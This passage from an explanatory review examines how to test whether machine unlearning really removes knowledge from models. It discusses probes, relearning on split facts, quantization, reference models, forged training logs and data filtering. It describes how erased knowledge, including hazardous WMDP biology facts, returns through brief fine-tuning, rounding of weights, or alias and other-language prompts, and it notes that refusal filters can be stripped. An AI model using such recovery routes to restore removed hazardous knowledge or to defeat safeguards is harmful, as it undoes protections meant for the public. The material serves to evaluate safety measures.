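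DF-MCQ trains the model to give equal probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions, so the entropy of 1.61 mainly shows that the training worked. The yes-or-no questions are a more independent test. The model still said "yes" to true answers more often than to false ones, by 12 to 20 percentage points. This only hints at remaining knowledge, because just 23 questions contained a true answer. Sun and colleagues also point out that a model can guess some facts, such as nationality, from a person's name. Testing a model that had never read about these people would show how well such guessing works.

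A correct answer that a model without the knowledge could not have guessed is strong evidence that the knowledge remains, and testing for one requires no access to the activations. Failure to get a correct answer shows only that the questions tried, in the formats used, didn't bring the knowledge out.

### Traces in the first words of an answer

A model that refuses to name someone may still assign the name a noticeable probability while generating the refusal. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) used this probability to judge their own unlearning method in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. The method first masks a person's direction in the activations, which is the difference between the average activations for prompts about the person and for artificial noise. It then trains the model on the masked model's refusals, so that it learns to refuse without the mask.

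The researchers measured how often the model mentioned the person and calculated a ratio called EL10, which summarises the probability of the name in the first steps of the output. They called the result "true erasure" if the model mentioned the person in at most 5% of answers and EL10 was below 1. If mentions were that rare but EL10 was above 1, they called it obfuscation. Of nine language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, four showed true erasure, with EL10 between 0.020 and 0.066. Three showed obfuscation, with EL10 between 3.06 and 11.03, and two still mentioned the person in more than 5% of answers.

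A high EL10 can reveal that a model still holds a fact it refuses to state, but a low EL10 can't establish that the fact has been erased. Qwen 3B, one of the two models that mentioned the person too often, had an EL10 of only 0.028, lower than three of the four models classed as truly erased, yet it gave the name in 6.7% of its answers. Because EL10 measures the model's output probabilities, it also provides little direct evidence about earlier layers.

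Training also optimizes nearly the same quantity, since one term of the loss lowers the probability of the person's name within a refusal. When Mahmood and colleagues left this term out for Llama 8B, EL10 rose from 0.066 to 1.275 and the label changed from "true erasure" to "obfuscation". The label may therefore depend on whether training has suppressed the name in refusals, and a model could be labeled "true erasure" while keeping other facts about the person.

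Other ways of asking did bring back information. Mahmood and colleagues tried nine kinds of questions, including ones that used aliases, other languages or pressure to answer. Depending on the kind of question, 40% to 89% of attempts succeeded before unlearning and 5% to 34% succeeded afterwards. They accept that measures like EL10 are proxies and say they do not guarantee that the information is irrecoverable, which is hard to reconcile with calling the result true erasure.

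### Classifiers trained on activations

A probe in the usual sense reads a model's internal activations rather than its output. *Suppression is not Deletion* tested four ways to make code-writing models with about 7 billion parameters forget outdated library functions. The methods were ordinary fine-tuning, gradient ascent with a term to protect other knowledge, training on replacement answers, and a weight edit that subtracts the effect of earlier fine-tuning. The models became less likely to write outdated code when prompted directly. But at every checkpoint during unlearning, linear probes distinguished outdated from current usage about as well as in the original model.

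The strength of this evidence depends on the models' input when the researchers recorded the activations. If the input already contained an old or a new function name, the activations would differ even in a model that stored no information about which was outdated. If the input contained neither, that information would have to come from the weights. The study also found that a small amount of fine-tuning brought the outdated code back in two model families and for two libraries, which is further evidence that the knowledge survived.

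Image classifiers have the same problem, because a bird is visible in the picture whether or not the network has a class for birds. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a linear probe recognised the forgotten CIFAR-10 class with 98.2% accuracy in the original network and 45.1% in one retrained without the class. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), however, the forgotten class remained easy to separate even after retraining. A probe accuracy of 80% would therefore suggest leftover knowledge in the first study but might be normal in the second. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) proposes subtracting the score of a retrained network to account for this. Retraining is usually too expensive for language models, so *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compares activations with those for questions about invented authors, who cannot have appeared in any model's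 training data.

A positive result also depends on labelled examples that the tester supplies. It shows that someone who has labelled pictures of birds can train a new readout for them, but not that an outsider could recover the class from the released model alone. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) therefore measures the two separately, using synthetic inputs to test recovery from the model alone.

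The strength of the probe also matters. A weak probe can miss information that is still there, as the linear probe did in the toy network, and a strong one may have learned the task itself. Testers can guard against both errors by trying several kinds of probe and training each kind, with the same examples, on both the unlearned model and a model that never learned the feature. A higher score on the unlearned model is evidence of leftover information. If no probe scores higher, the developer can say only that these probes found no excess information at the layers tested. A different probe or layer might still reveal some.

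## Trying to bring the forgotten material back

A relearning test covers the whole model, whereas a probe is applied to one layer at a time. The tester trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether the lost behaviour returns. If the behaviour returns after training that could not have taught it, the model must have retained it. Training on the forgotten material could teach it to any capable model, so testers either train on something else or give a reference model the same training and compare the two.

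### Splitting the facts

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger test whether a model can recover forgotten facts without being retrained on them. They make a model forget a set of independent facts, split the set at random into two parts, *T* and *V*, then retrain the model on *T* and test it on *V*. Knowing the year of one battle doesn't reveal the year an unrelated bridge opened, so training on *T* cannot teach the model the facts in *V*. If accuracy on *V* rises well above guessing, the information must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

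Training on *T* can affect *V* because unlearning may leave the facts in place and give the model a general habit of answering such questions wrongly. Retraining on *T* weakens that habit, which makes the answers to *V* accessible too. Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that retraining should make the model "try" to answer, which helps only if it still has the information.

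Suppose, for example, that a model answers 80% of the questions in *V* correctly, each with four options, and that training it on *T* doesn't change this. Unlearning lowers its accuracy on *V* to 30%, and retraining on *T* then raises it to 72%. Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on *V* after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model on *V* after the same retraining).

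In this example, the recovery rate is 72/80 = 90%. The original model gets the same retraining so that general gains, such as those from practice with the question format, don't count as recovery. A model without any trace of the facts would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly, for a recovery rate of 25/80 = 31%. If we subtract the 25 points due to guessing from both accuracies, the recovery rate is (72 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 85%.

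### How much came back

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Three of their collections contained facts that the model had learned in pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. These were the years of twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and questions on hazardous topics from the WMDP benchmark, which they filtered to reduce overlap between questions. They had the model unlearn the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it, so a method that had only disrupted one format would not pass.

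They compared gradient difference with two other unlearning methods. One, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disturbs the activations in some layers when the model reads material it should forget. The other trains the model on incorrect answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. On facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods.

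The need to protect other knowledge does not explain these results. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical years so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still brought most of the years back. Even methods with no protection for other knowledge often left the facts recoverable.

To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, they also built a model with knowledge in a known location. They taught it made-up birthdays while the second half of its layers stayed frozen, so the facts had to be in the first half. They then froze the first half and made the model forget some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, compared with 82% on others from the same collection. After retraining on *T*, accuracy on *V* rose to 83%. The test therefore worked even though the model had hidden only particular people's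 birthdays, not birthdays in general.

The test could still miss facts that are hidden separately. If a different part of the network blocked each fact, unblocking those in *T* might not unblock those in *V*. The test also doesn't suit broad skills. Deeb and Roger point out that it is hard to divide the ability to write code into two parts so that practising one does not teach the other.

### Facts learned in fine-tuning

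The results differed for facts the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger generated random names and birth years, taught them to the model, and then made it forget them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers, but it remained high for RMU.

A recovery rate below 35% is close to what we would expect from a model without the facts. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on *T*. Its accuracy on *V* was at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, guessing alone could produce a recovery rate of around 30%. The control model's low accuracy also confirms that the birthdays in *T* reveal little about those in *V*.

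In the first version of the experiment, the test did recover the birthdays. An anonymous reviewer's comments then led Deeb and Roger to find that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. According to a correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, the test no longer recovered the birthdays after they fixed the error, while the results for the three pretrained collections stayed the same. The reliability of a relearning test therefore depends on how independent and accurate its facts are.

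Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts will overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining. However, they tested only one collection of invented facts. Since their 2024 results, other studies have examined whether forgotten material can return without any related training, and what happens inside the model when it does.

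### Training on retained data alone

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and made it forget 500 of the 5,000 airplane images, choosing ones that showed unusual airplanes. A network trained without those 500 images classified slightly fewer than half of them correctly, so it had room to improve.

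Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forgotten images down to around 50%, the same as in the network retrained from scratch. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the networks further on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100% in several of the unlearned networks but stayed almost the same in the retrained one. The retain set alone can't explain that rise, so those networks must have kept information about the forgotten images.

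The forgotten images had to be unusual. With typical airplanes, the retrained network was almost perfect from the start because it had learned to recognise airplanes from the other images, so high accuracy after further training would not have been evidence about the forgotten images. Accuracy on ordinary test images remained high, and the results were similar when the 500 forgotten images came from all ten classes, so the networks had not simply started to call everything an airplane.

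Recovery may happen because training on the retained images pulls the weights back to where they were. Suppose a weight was 1.0 after the original training, the value that best fits the retained images, and unlearning moves it to 0.8. Further training on the retained images will then push it back towards 1.0, and the old answers to the forgotten images may return with it. Consistent with this explanation, recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues used new images from the same ten classes instead of the retained ones. The methods most prone to recovery had also moved the weights least.

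### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Language models can also recover from a much larger loss of performance. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) mainly tested Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They made the models forget scientific abstracts, computer code or mathematical problems, using six standard methods based on gradient ascent, negative preference optimization or random labels. Some models received one request to forget material, and others received up to 100 in sequence. They then trained the models briefly on the forgotten material, or on the same amount of retained or unrelated data.

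Forgetting can be classified by whether it is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. It is catastrophic if performance on retained material collapses along with performance on the forget set, and reversible if relearning restores performance on the forget set to nearly its original level. The ideal is irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, in which relearning does not bring back the forgotten material and the model still performs well on the rest.

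They compared each layer's activations before and after unlearning to see what had changed inside the models. For one measure, the mean PCA distance, they used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the original model's activations varied most. They then measured how far the average activation had moved in the plane of those directions and averaged the result over all layers. They also used centered kernel alignment and Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

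The table shows results for Yi-6B after 100 requests with gradient ascent and relearning on the forget set. It lists accuracy on the forget set first, then on the retain set. The original model scored 78.9% and 65.5%. The distances are for inputs from the forget set.

| Learning rate in unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | PCA distance after unlearning | PCA distance after relearning |
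|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% / 14.4% | 80.8% / 65.2% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% / 6.2% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 1.8% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

At the two lower learning rates, the models were nearly useless after unlearning, but brief relearning restored them. They recovered even on the retain set, which the relearning data did not include. A few updates on other text could hardly have taught the models all that material again, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning. Before any relearning, accuracy was poor in all three models, but the PCA distance already distinguished these two from the third.

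The third model could hardly do anything after relearning, and its activations had moved almost as far on retained material (121.5) as on forgotten material (133.2). It is not an example of successful removal, because a model this damaged may be unable to learn anything at all. To interpret a failed recovery, a tester also needs to check whether the model can still learn something new at a normal speed.

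The recovery on the forget set is harder to interpret because the models were trained on the same material used in the test. In two settings, a model that had unlearned with negative preference optimization reached 83.8% on the forget set after relearning, above the original 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model's representations. A simpler explanation is the additional training on the test material. Giving the original model the same extra training would show how much this contributes.

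Some results also don't fit the categories well. After six requests with negative preference optimization, accuracy on the forget set was 71.6%. Relearning left it at 71.2%, well short of 78.9%, but Xu and colleagues describe this case as reversible. In another model, after six requests with gradient ascent and ordinary training on retained data, relearning lowered accuracy on the forget set from 77.0% to 61.6%. Relearning can evidently do damage itself, so when accuracy fails to recover, the test may be the cause.

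In the main experiments, no model showed irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, and relearning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Xu and colleagues did report a "seemingly irreversible" case with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8% after unlearning and rose only to 46.9% after relearning on retained data alone. In a similar experiment, relearning on unrelated data raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. Neither experiment used any of the forget set, which was the most efficient relearning data in their own comparisons. Accuracy on retained data had also fallen by 9.6 and 14.1 percentage points, so the damage to other knowledge was considerable.

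### Storing the weights at lower precision

Forgotten material can sometimes return without any training when developers quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to a coarser set of values. They often do this to save memory. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten material, so if the material returns, that is strong evidence that the weights still contained it.

Suppose a weight is 0.52 in the original model and 0.49 after unlearning. If the coarser format allows only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.5 and the change is lost. A change of the same size can survive, as when 0.56 and 0.53 round to 0.6 and 0.5. If weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a change of 0.03 survives rounding about 30% of the time and a change of 0.003 about 3% of the time, so small changes across many weights are especially likely to be lost.

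Siddiqui and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which quantization alone restored forgotten knowledge in language models, but they did not find this in their image classifiers. As precision decreased, accuracy on the forgotten images stayed the same until the weights had about 8 bits each, and then the networks stopped working. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that language models are more vulnerable because unlearning in them spreads tiny changes over a huge number of weights.

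Xu and colleagues likewise report that quantization failed to restore language models that had collapsed after repeated unlearning, though relearning could restore them. This fits the rounding explanation if unlearning had changed the models' weights too much for rounding to undo. The result also means a model can pass a quantization test and still hold the forgotten material.

At very low precision, most of the broken image classifiers scored 100% on the forgotten airplane class, but only because they labeled every image an airplane.

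### What to compare relearning with

When the relearning data include some of the forgotten material, the tester needs a reference model. Siddiqui and colleagues express this as a condition on two models that get the same further training:

accuracy(unlearned model + relearning data) ≤ accuracy(reference model + relearning data).

The accuracy is measured on forgotten examples that are not in the relearning data. In the airplane experiment, training on 100 relearning examples slightly raised the reference model's accuracy on the other forgotten airplanes through ordinary learning.

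Comparing the model with a reference model also accounts for the effect of related knowledge. A model that has forgotten a person's biography may relearn it quickly because it retains knowledge of the person's country, profession and period. This isn't a failure of unlearning if the developer meant to keep that knowledge, and a reference model with the same knowledge would learn the biography just as quickly.

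However, accuracy needs to be measured several times during relearning. Suppose unlearning has taught a model to avoid the right answers, so it starts at 5% accuracy while a reference model starts at 20%. After 10 updates, the unlearned model reaches 70% and the reference model 35%. After 200 updates, both reach 95%. A tester who checks only before relearning or after 200 updates would miss the unlearned model's faster recovery. Both models also need the same amount of training and an equally thorough search for good training settings. If the tester tries ten learning rates on the unlearned model and one on the reference model, the unlearned model may recover faster only because of the extra search.

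Such a reference rarely exists for large language models because retraining them is usually too expensive. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside auditors don't have access to the training data. Splitting the facts partly avoids this problem because the tested facts never appear in the relearning data. It still leaves some need for a baseline, because a model without a particular fact might do better than chance. For example, someone who knows roughly when the Second World War took place can guess the year of many battles.

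Slow relearning can also be misleading. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a method that makes relearning take as long as possible. Its analysis assumes a simplified, bowl-shaped loss and training by gradient descent. Under these assumptions, the maximum delay depends on the loss on the forget set and on the condition number, the ratio between the loss's steepest and shallowest curvature. A large condition number slows gradient descent because steps small enough for the steep directions make little progress in the shallow ones. A model that still contains the information could therefore relearn it slowly because of the shape of its loss. Deeb and Roger criticise relearning time for the same reason.

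A failure to recover the material shows only that the procedure did not recover it with the amount of training used. The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a test that removes a direction from the activations and compares the effect with that of removing matched and random directions. The test recovered some knowledge after certain unlearning methods, but there was no confirmed recovery after gradient difference. Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after gradient difference by retraining on some of the forgotten facts. The experiments are not directly comparable, but a developer who had run only the less sensitive test could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

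### Methods built to resist relearning

The methods most prone to recovery had left the weights close to their original values, so Siddiqui and colleagues tried moving the weights further away. One of their methods adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, even when the relearning data contained some forgotten images. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

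Distance from the original weights is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure removal. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, can change many weights without changing anything the network computes. A network could therefore be far from its original weights and still retain everything it had learned. Comparison with a retrained network is stronger evidence than distance.

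A resistance method may also fail outside the setting it was designed for. Tampering attack resistance (TAR) trains a model to withstand simulated attempts at relearning. It had succeeded in language models but gave the image classifiers no additional protection. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a language model's representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning harder. When they searched more training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Testing only a few settings might have made RepNoise look much more effective.

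Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, combine unlearning with a refusal mechanism. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every possible word a score *z*, and the probabilities depend on the differences between the scores. They summarise the scores with a quantity called free energy:

*E* = −log Σ exp(*z*).

Training raises the energy on forgotten material and keeps it low on retained material. If a response's energy exceeds a threshold when the model is in use, a filter replaces that response with a refusal.

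*Distinguishable Deletion* describes free energy in its lay summary as a measure of how uniform the model's predictions are, with uniform predictions as the goal. But subtracting the same amount from every score raises the energy without changing any probability, so high energy alone is no evidence that the model has lost an answer. For example, the scores (5, 1, 1) give the first word a probability of 96% and an energy of −5.0. If training lowers each score by 3, to (2, −2, −2), the energy rises to −2.0, but the first word's probability stays at 96%. Three equal scores of 1 give a slightly lower energy of −2.1, although the model then has no preference among the words.

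Other measurements suggest that training did more than shift the scores. Yang, Yu and colleagues tested their method on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. The erasure score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.16 to 9.48 out of 10. This score is the harmonic mean of four measures, so all four must be high. One is based on the probability the model gives to reworded correct answers, which must have averaged about 0.18 or less.

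To test resistance to relearning, they trained the unlearned model for one pass over the forgotten material, using TOFU and a set of passages from the Harry Potter books. They report that performance hardly deteriorated, which they attribute to stable energy values that keep the refusals reliable. This is evidence that the complete system resists a small amount of relearning. It is weaker evidence about the weights, because the filter could still trigger refusals even if the underlying model had relearned the answers. As with the mask on the skin classifier, anyone with the model's files could remove the filter.

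The near absence of change is ambiguous. Training on the correct answers should at least partly teach them even to a model that has never seen them. If it doesn't, one pass may be too little training to reveal anything, or the filter may hide what the model has learned. TOFU also uses facts that a model learns by fine-tuning, and in Deeb and Roger's experiments such facts were easier to remove than facts from pretraining. A more informative test would switch off the filter, train the model for longer, and give the same training to a model that had never learned about the invented authors.

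## Comparison with models that never learned the feature

A model that never learned the feature is the baseline for probes and relearning tests. It is also the target in the usual formal definition of unlearning, under which an unlearned model should be what training would have produced without the forget set. Because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random, the same data can produce many different models, so the definition compares probability distributions over models.

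### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let *A* be the training algorithm, *D* the training data, *U* the forget set and *M* the unlearning method. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) gives the exact form of the standard:

distribution of *M*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *U*) = distribution of *A*(*D* without *U*).

Approximate unlearning requires only that the resulting model be close to one that never learned the feature. Some researchers measure closeness by comparing the models' weights, while Ren and colleagues compare the probabilities that the models give to each output. By the second standard, a method could succeed by adding instructions to the prompt without changing the weights.

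The simplest exact method is to retrain from scratch. A developer can reduce the computation by splitting the data into parts, training a separate network on each part and combining their answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only one network. Approximate methods change the existing weights instead. For example, amnesiac machine learning records the update that each batch of examples makes during training and later subtracts the updates from batches with unwanted data.

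Subtracting an example's update doesn't generally give the same model as retraining without that example, because each update depends on the ones before it. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards the example's value. An example with value 4 moves the weight to 2, and a second example with value 2 leaves it there. Subtracting the first update returns the weight to 0, but training on the second example alone would have moved it to 1. The first example still influences the result because it made the second update zero.

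### Why the final weights cannot prove deletion

Even if a model had exactly the same weights as a retrained one, that would not prove that its developer had deleted anything. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training with and without a given example can lead to the same weights. Networks usually learn from small batches, and each update depends only on the average gradient over the batch. If every example pulls a weight towards its own value, a batch with values 1 and 5 has the same effect as one with values 2 and 4. A developer who has to delete the 5 could leave the model unchanged and claim to have used the second batch instead.

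Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They consider a training log that lists the weights *w*ₜ and the batch *x*ₜ at each step. An auditor accepts the log if repeating each step gives the next recorded weights to within a small error:

*d*(*w*ₜ₊₁, *g*(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ)) ≤ *ε*,

where *g* is the update rule and *d* a distance. Some tolerance is necessary because different hardware rounds differently. To forge the log, the developer keeps all the weights and replaces only the batches that contain the unwanted example. Thudi and colleagues prove that suitable replacements exist under certain assumptions about how the data were collected, and they found replacements for standard models and datasets.

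"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm. A developer can claim to have run a particular procedure, but an auditor needs evidence that it ran. Verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a given program produced a given result, could provide that evidence.

The argument is strongest for single records, which often have close substitutes in the rest of the data. It is probably much weaker for a whole body of knowledge, since batches of English text are unlikely to reproduce the updates from Korean text. Comparing distributions also remains meaningful, but an auditor can't establish that two distributions are equal from one model, which is only a single draw, and usually has no retrained models to compare it with. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*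 therefore replaces the comparison with a statistical independence condition that an auditor can check, and proves that this condition, together with a requirement that the model stay useful, implies approximate unlearning.

### Equal outputs with different features

Suppose an auditor does have a retrained model and finds that it gives the same outputs as the unlearned one. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that this agreement can disappear after a single update. They write a network as *f*(*x*) = *W*ᵀ*φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) holds the last layer's activations and *W* is the prediction head, the final set of readout weights. If a developer updates only the head on example *i*, with step size *η*, the output for example *j* changes by

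−*η* (*φ*(*x*ᵢ) · *φ*(*x*ⱼ)) *g*ᵢ,

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output for example *i*. The change depends on how similar the activations for the two examples are, which the original outputs don't reveal.

For example, let the head be (1, 1) in both models. The retrained model represents two images as (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the unlearned model represents both as (1, 0). Both models output 1 for each image. An update that raises the output for the first image to 1.5 leaves the second at 1 in the retrained model but raises it to 1.5 in the unlearned one.

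Their Proposition 3.1 adds up these differences. Let *Δ*ᵢ be the difference between the two models' outputs on all examples after an update on example *i*. If the outputs were equal before the update and no *g*ᵢ is zero, then

Σᵢ ‖*Δ*ᵢ‖² / (*η*²‖*g*ᵢ‖²) = Σᵢⱼ (*φ*_r(*x*ᵢ) · *φ*_r(*x*ⱼ) − *φ*_u(*x*ᵢ) · *φ*_u(*x*ⱼ))²,

where r stands for the retrained model and u for the unlearned one. The models still agree after every such update only if all the similarities match. A test of current outputs is therefore not enough if anyone will train the model further.

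### When retraining learns something new

Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which the retrained model has a feature that the original lacked. Each example has a label *y* of 1 or −1, a shortcut value *s* = *cy* that always determines the label, and two other values, *z*₁ and *z*₂, that are each randomly 1 or −1. The product *z*₁*z*₂ equals the label in the retained examples and the opposite of the label in the forgotten examples. Neither *z*₁ nor *z*₂ alone predicts the label, so a network must combine them to use this feature, known as XOR.

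The forgotten examples can be an arbitrarily small share *ε* of the data. To make up for their small number, the construction multiplies their *z* values by √(1 − *ε*) and those of the retained examples by √*ε*. With *ε* = 0.01, the product has size 0.01 in the 99% of examples that are retained and size 0.99, with the opposite sign, in the 1% that are forgotten. The two contributions cancel because 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.99, so the original network learns only the shortcut.

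After the deletion, both the shortcut and the XOR feature predict the label. The network is

*f* = *as* + ½(*u*ᵀ*z*)² − ½(*v*ᵀ*z*)²,

where *z* now contains the rescaled values. It can represent the product because a product is a difference of two squares. All the updates share a factor that shrinks as the network fits the data better. Apart from this factor, the update to *a* is constant, while the updates to *u* and *v* are proportional in size to their current values, so the XOR feature eventually outgrows the shortcut. As training continues, the shortcut's strength becomes negligible by comparison, even though the shortcut still predicts every retained label perfectly.

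Several unlearning methods fail to reproduce this change. If the developer trains the original network on random labels for the forgotten examples, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to that of the XOR feature approaches (1 − *ε*)/(2*ε*), or 49.5 for *ε* = 0.01. In the retrained network, this ratio approaches zero. Adding ordinary training on the retained examples still leads to 49.5. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the retrained network's ratio, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

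The cancellation is exact by design, so the construction shows that deletion can have this effect, but not how often real deletions do.

### Missing and leftover features in image classifiers

To look for similar differences in practice, Dolgova and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images in 20 groups. They deleted one class from each group, a fifth of the training images, and compared eight unlearning methods with retraining.

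They took each network's principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. Components from different training runs that responded alike to the same images counted as one feature. To measure how much of the retrained networks' knowledge was missing from the unlearned ones, they gave each retrained feature a strength *w* and a penalty *d* and calculated

√(Σ(*wd*)² / Σ*w*²).

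The penalty is 0 if some component of an unlearned network correlates with the feature at or above a threshold, and 0.87 if the highest correlation is half the threshold. A total of 0 means that every feature has a match, and a total of 1 means that no feature has even a partial match.

They then froze each network, trained a new head to classify flowers from the Flowers-102 dataset, and calculated the missing-feature score on flower images. The table shows the results, together with accuracy on CIFAR-100 before they replaced the head.

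| Model | Retained classes | Forgotten classes | Ordinary test images | Missing features | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100.0% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| Original | – | – | – | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation unlearning | 100.0% | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| NegGrad+ | 97.2% | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
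| SalUn | 94.9% | 0.9% | 66.3% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Random labels | 93.3% | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Unlearning with random labels made the network forget the deleted classes, but left its accuracy on flowers almost 15 percentage points below the retrained network's. The original network did nearly as well as the retrained one, so most of the useful features were there before unlearning, and the random labels evidently damaged them. The loss is therefore not an example of the XOR effect. Accuracy on flowers also doesn't measure forgetting, since influence unlearning scored highest among the unlearning methods by hardly changing the network.

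Representation unlearning is a clearer example of how little ordinary accuracy reveals. It came closest to the retrained network on the three CIFAR-100 measures, but its features on images of the forgotten classes differed most from the retrained network's. It also had one of the largest gaps in accuracy on the forgotten classes when Dolgova and colleagues trained a new head on the retained images and half of the forgotten ones.

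Replacing the head can hide such differences. With a new head trained only on retained images, all the networks scored 0% on the forgotten classes, including the one from influence unlearning, which had scored 100% before. The new head's training data included no examples with forgotten labels, so it did not learn to predict those labels, whatever the frozen layers detected.

Dolgova and colleagues tested whether the mismatched features caused the later differences by changing those features directly in the SalUn network. Inserting the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on datasets of flowers and pets, while inserting random features did not. When they also removed the leftover features, the network behaved more like a retrained one in the relearning test. Removing the leftover features and inserting random ones in place of the missing ones also helped, but less, so at least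 part of the effect comes from the specific features that retraining selects.

### What a reference model can inherit or infer

All the CIFAR-100 vision transformers in that study, including the retrained ones, started with weights from ImageNet-21k. The retrained networks had therefore probably learned features of the deleted classes before they saw any CIFAR-100 images. Comparing against them can show what the CIFAR-100 images contributed, but a feature that both networks got from pretraining won't appear as a difference. The earlier restoration test on birds also suggested that retraining from a pretrained checkpoint doesn't necessarily remove such features. Dolgova and colleagues did train vision transformers from scratch on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and most of the unlearned networks in that experiment stayed close to the original.

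Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, isolated the effect of the starting weights. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an otherwise identical reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's output probabilities on both languages until the two nearly matched. They trained a new model with random initial weights in the same way. Finally, they trained all three on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the reference model, while the new model learned it about as fast as the reference model. The two models trained to imitate the reference differed only in their starting weights, so the formerly bilingual model must have kept something useful for Korean that its outputs didn't show.

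Even retraining from random weights doesn't remove a feature that the model can infer from the remaining data. Suppose a developer deletes every document that gives a person's age, but a remaining document gives the person's year of birth. A model retrained from scratch could still work out the age. It would fully meet the formal standard, which concerns the influence of the deleted documents and not the fact itself. The same problem arises with skills. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues' reference model learned addition and subtraction but saw no arithmetic examples of multiplication or division. Since 3 × 4 is 4 + 4 + 4, such a model has some of what it needs to learn multiplication. Leaving out more related material reduces what the model can infer, but it also removes more legitimate knowledge.

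### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to meet the standard in a language model is to remove the unwanted material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The filter first searches each document for terms on a list drawn from 24,453 papers on the subject. Documents with at least two of these terms go to a classifier, a small language model trained to recognise relevant content. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the main model, and filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document that the word search flags, removing 8.42% of the documents in the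 main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. To use either version, a developer with a finished model would have to train a new one.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives 46% accuracy on these questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing the options side by side, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline.

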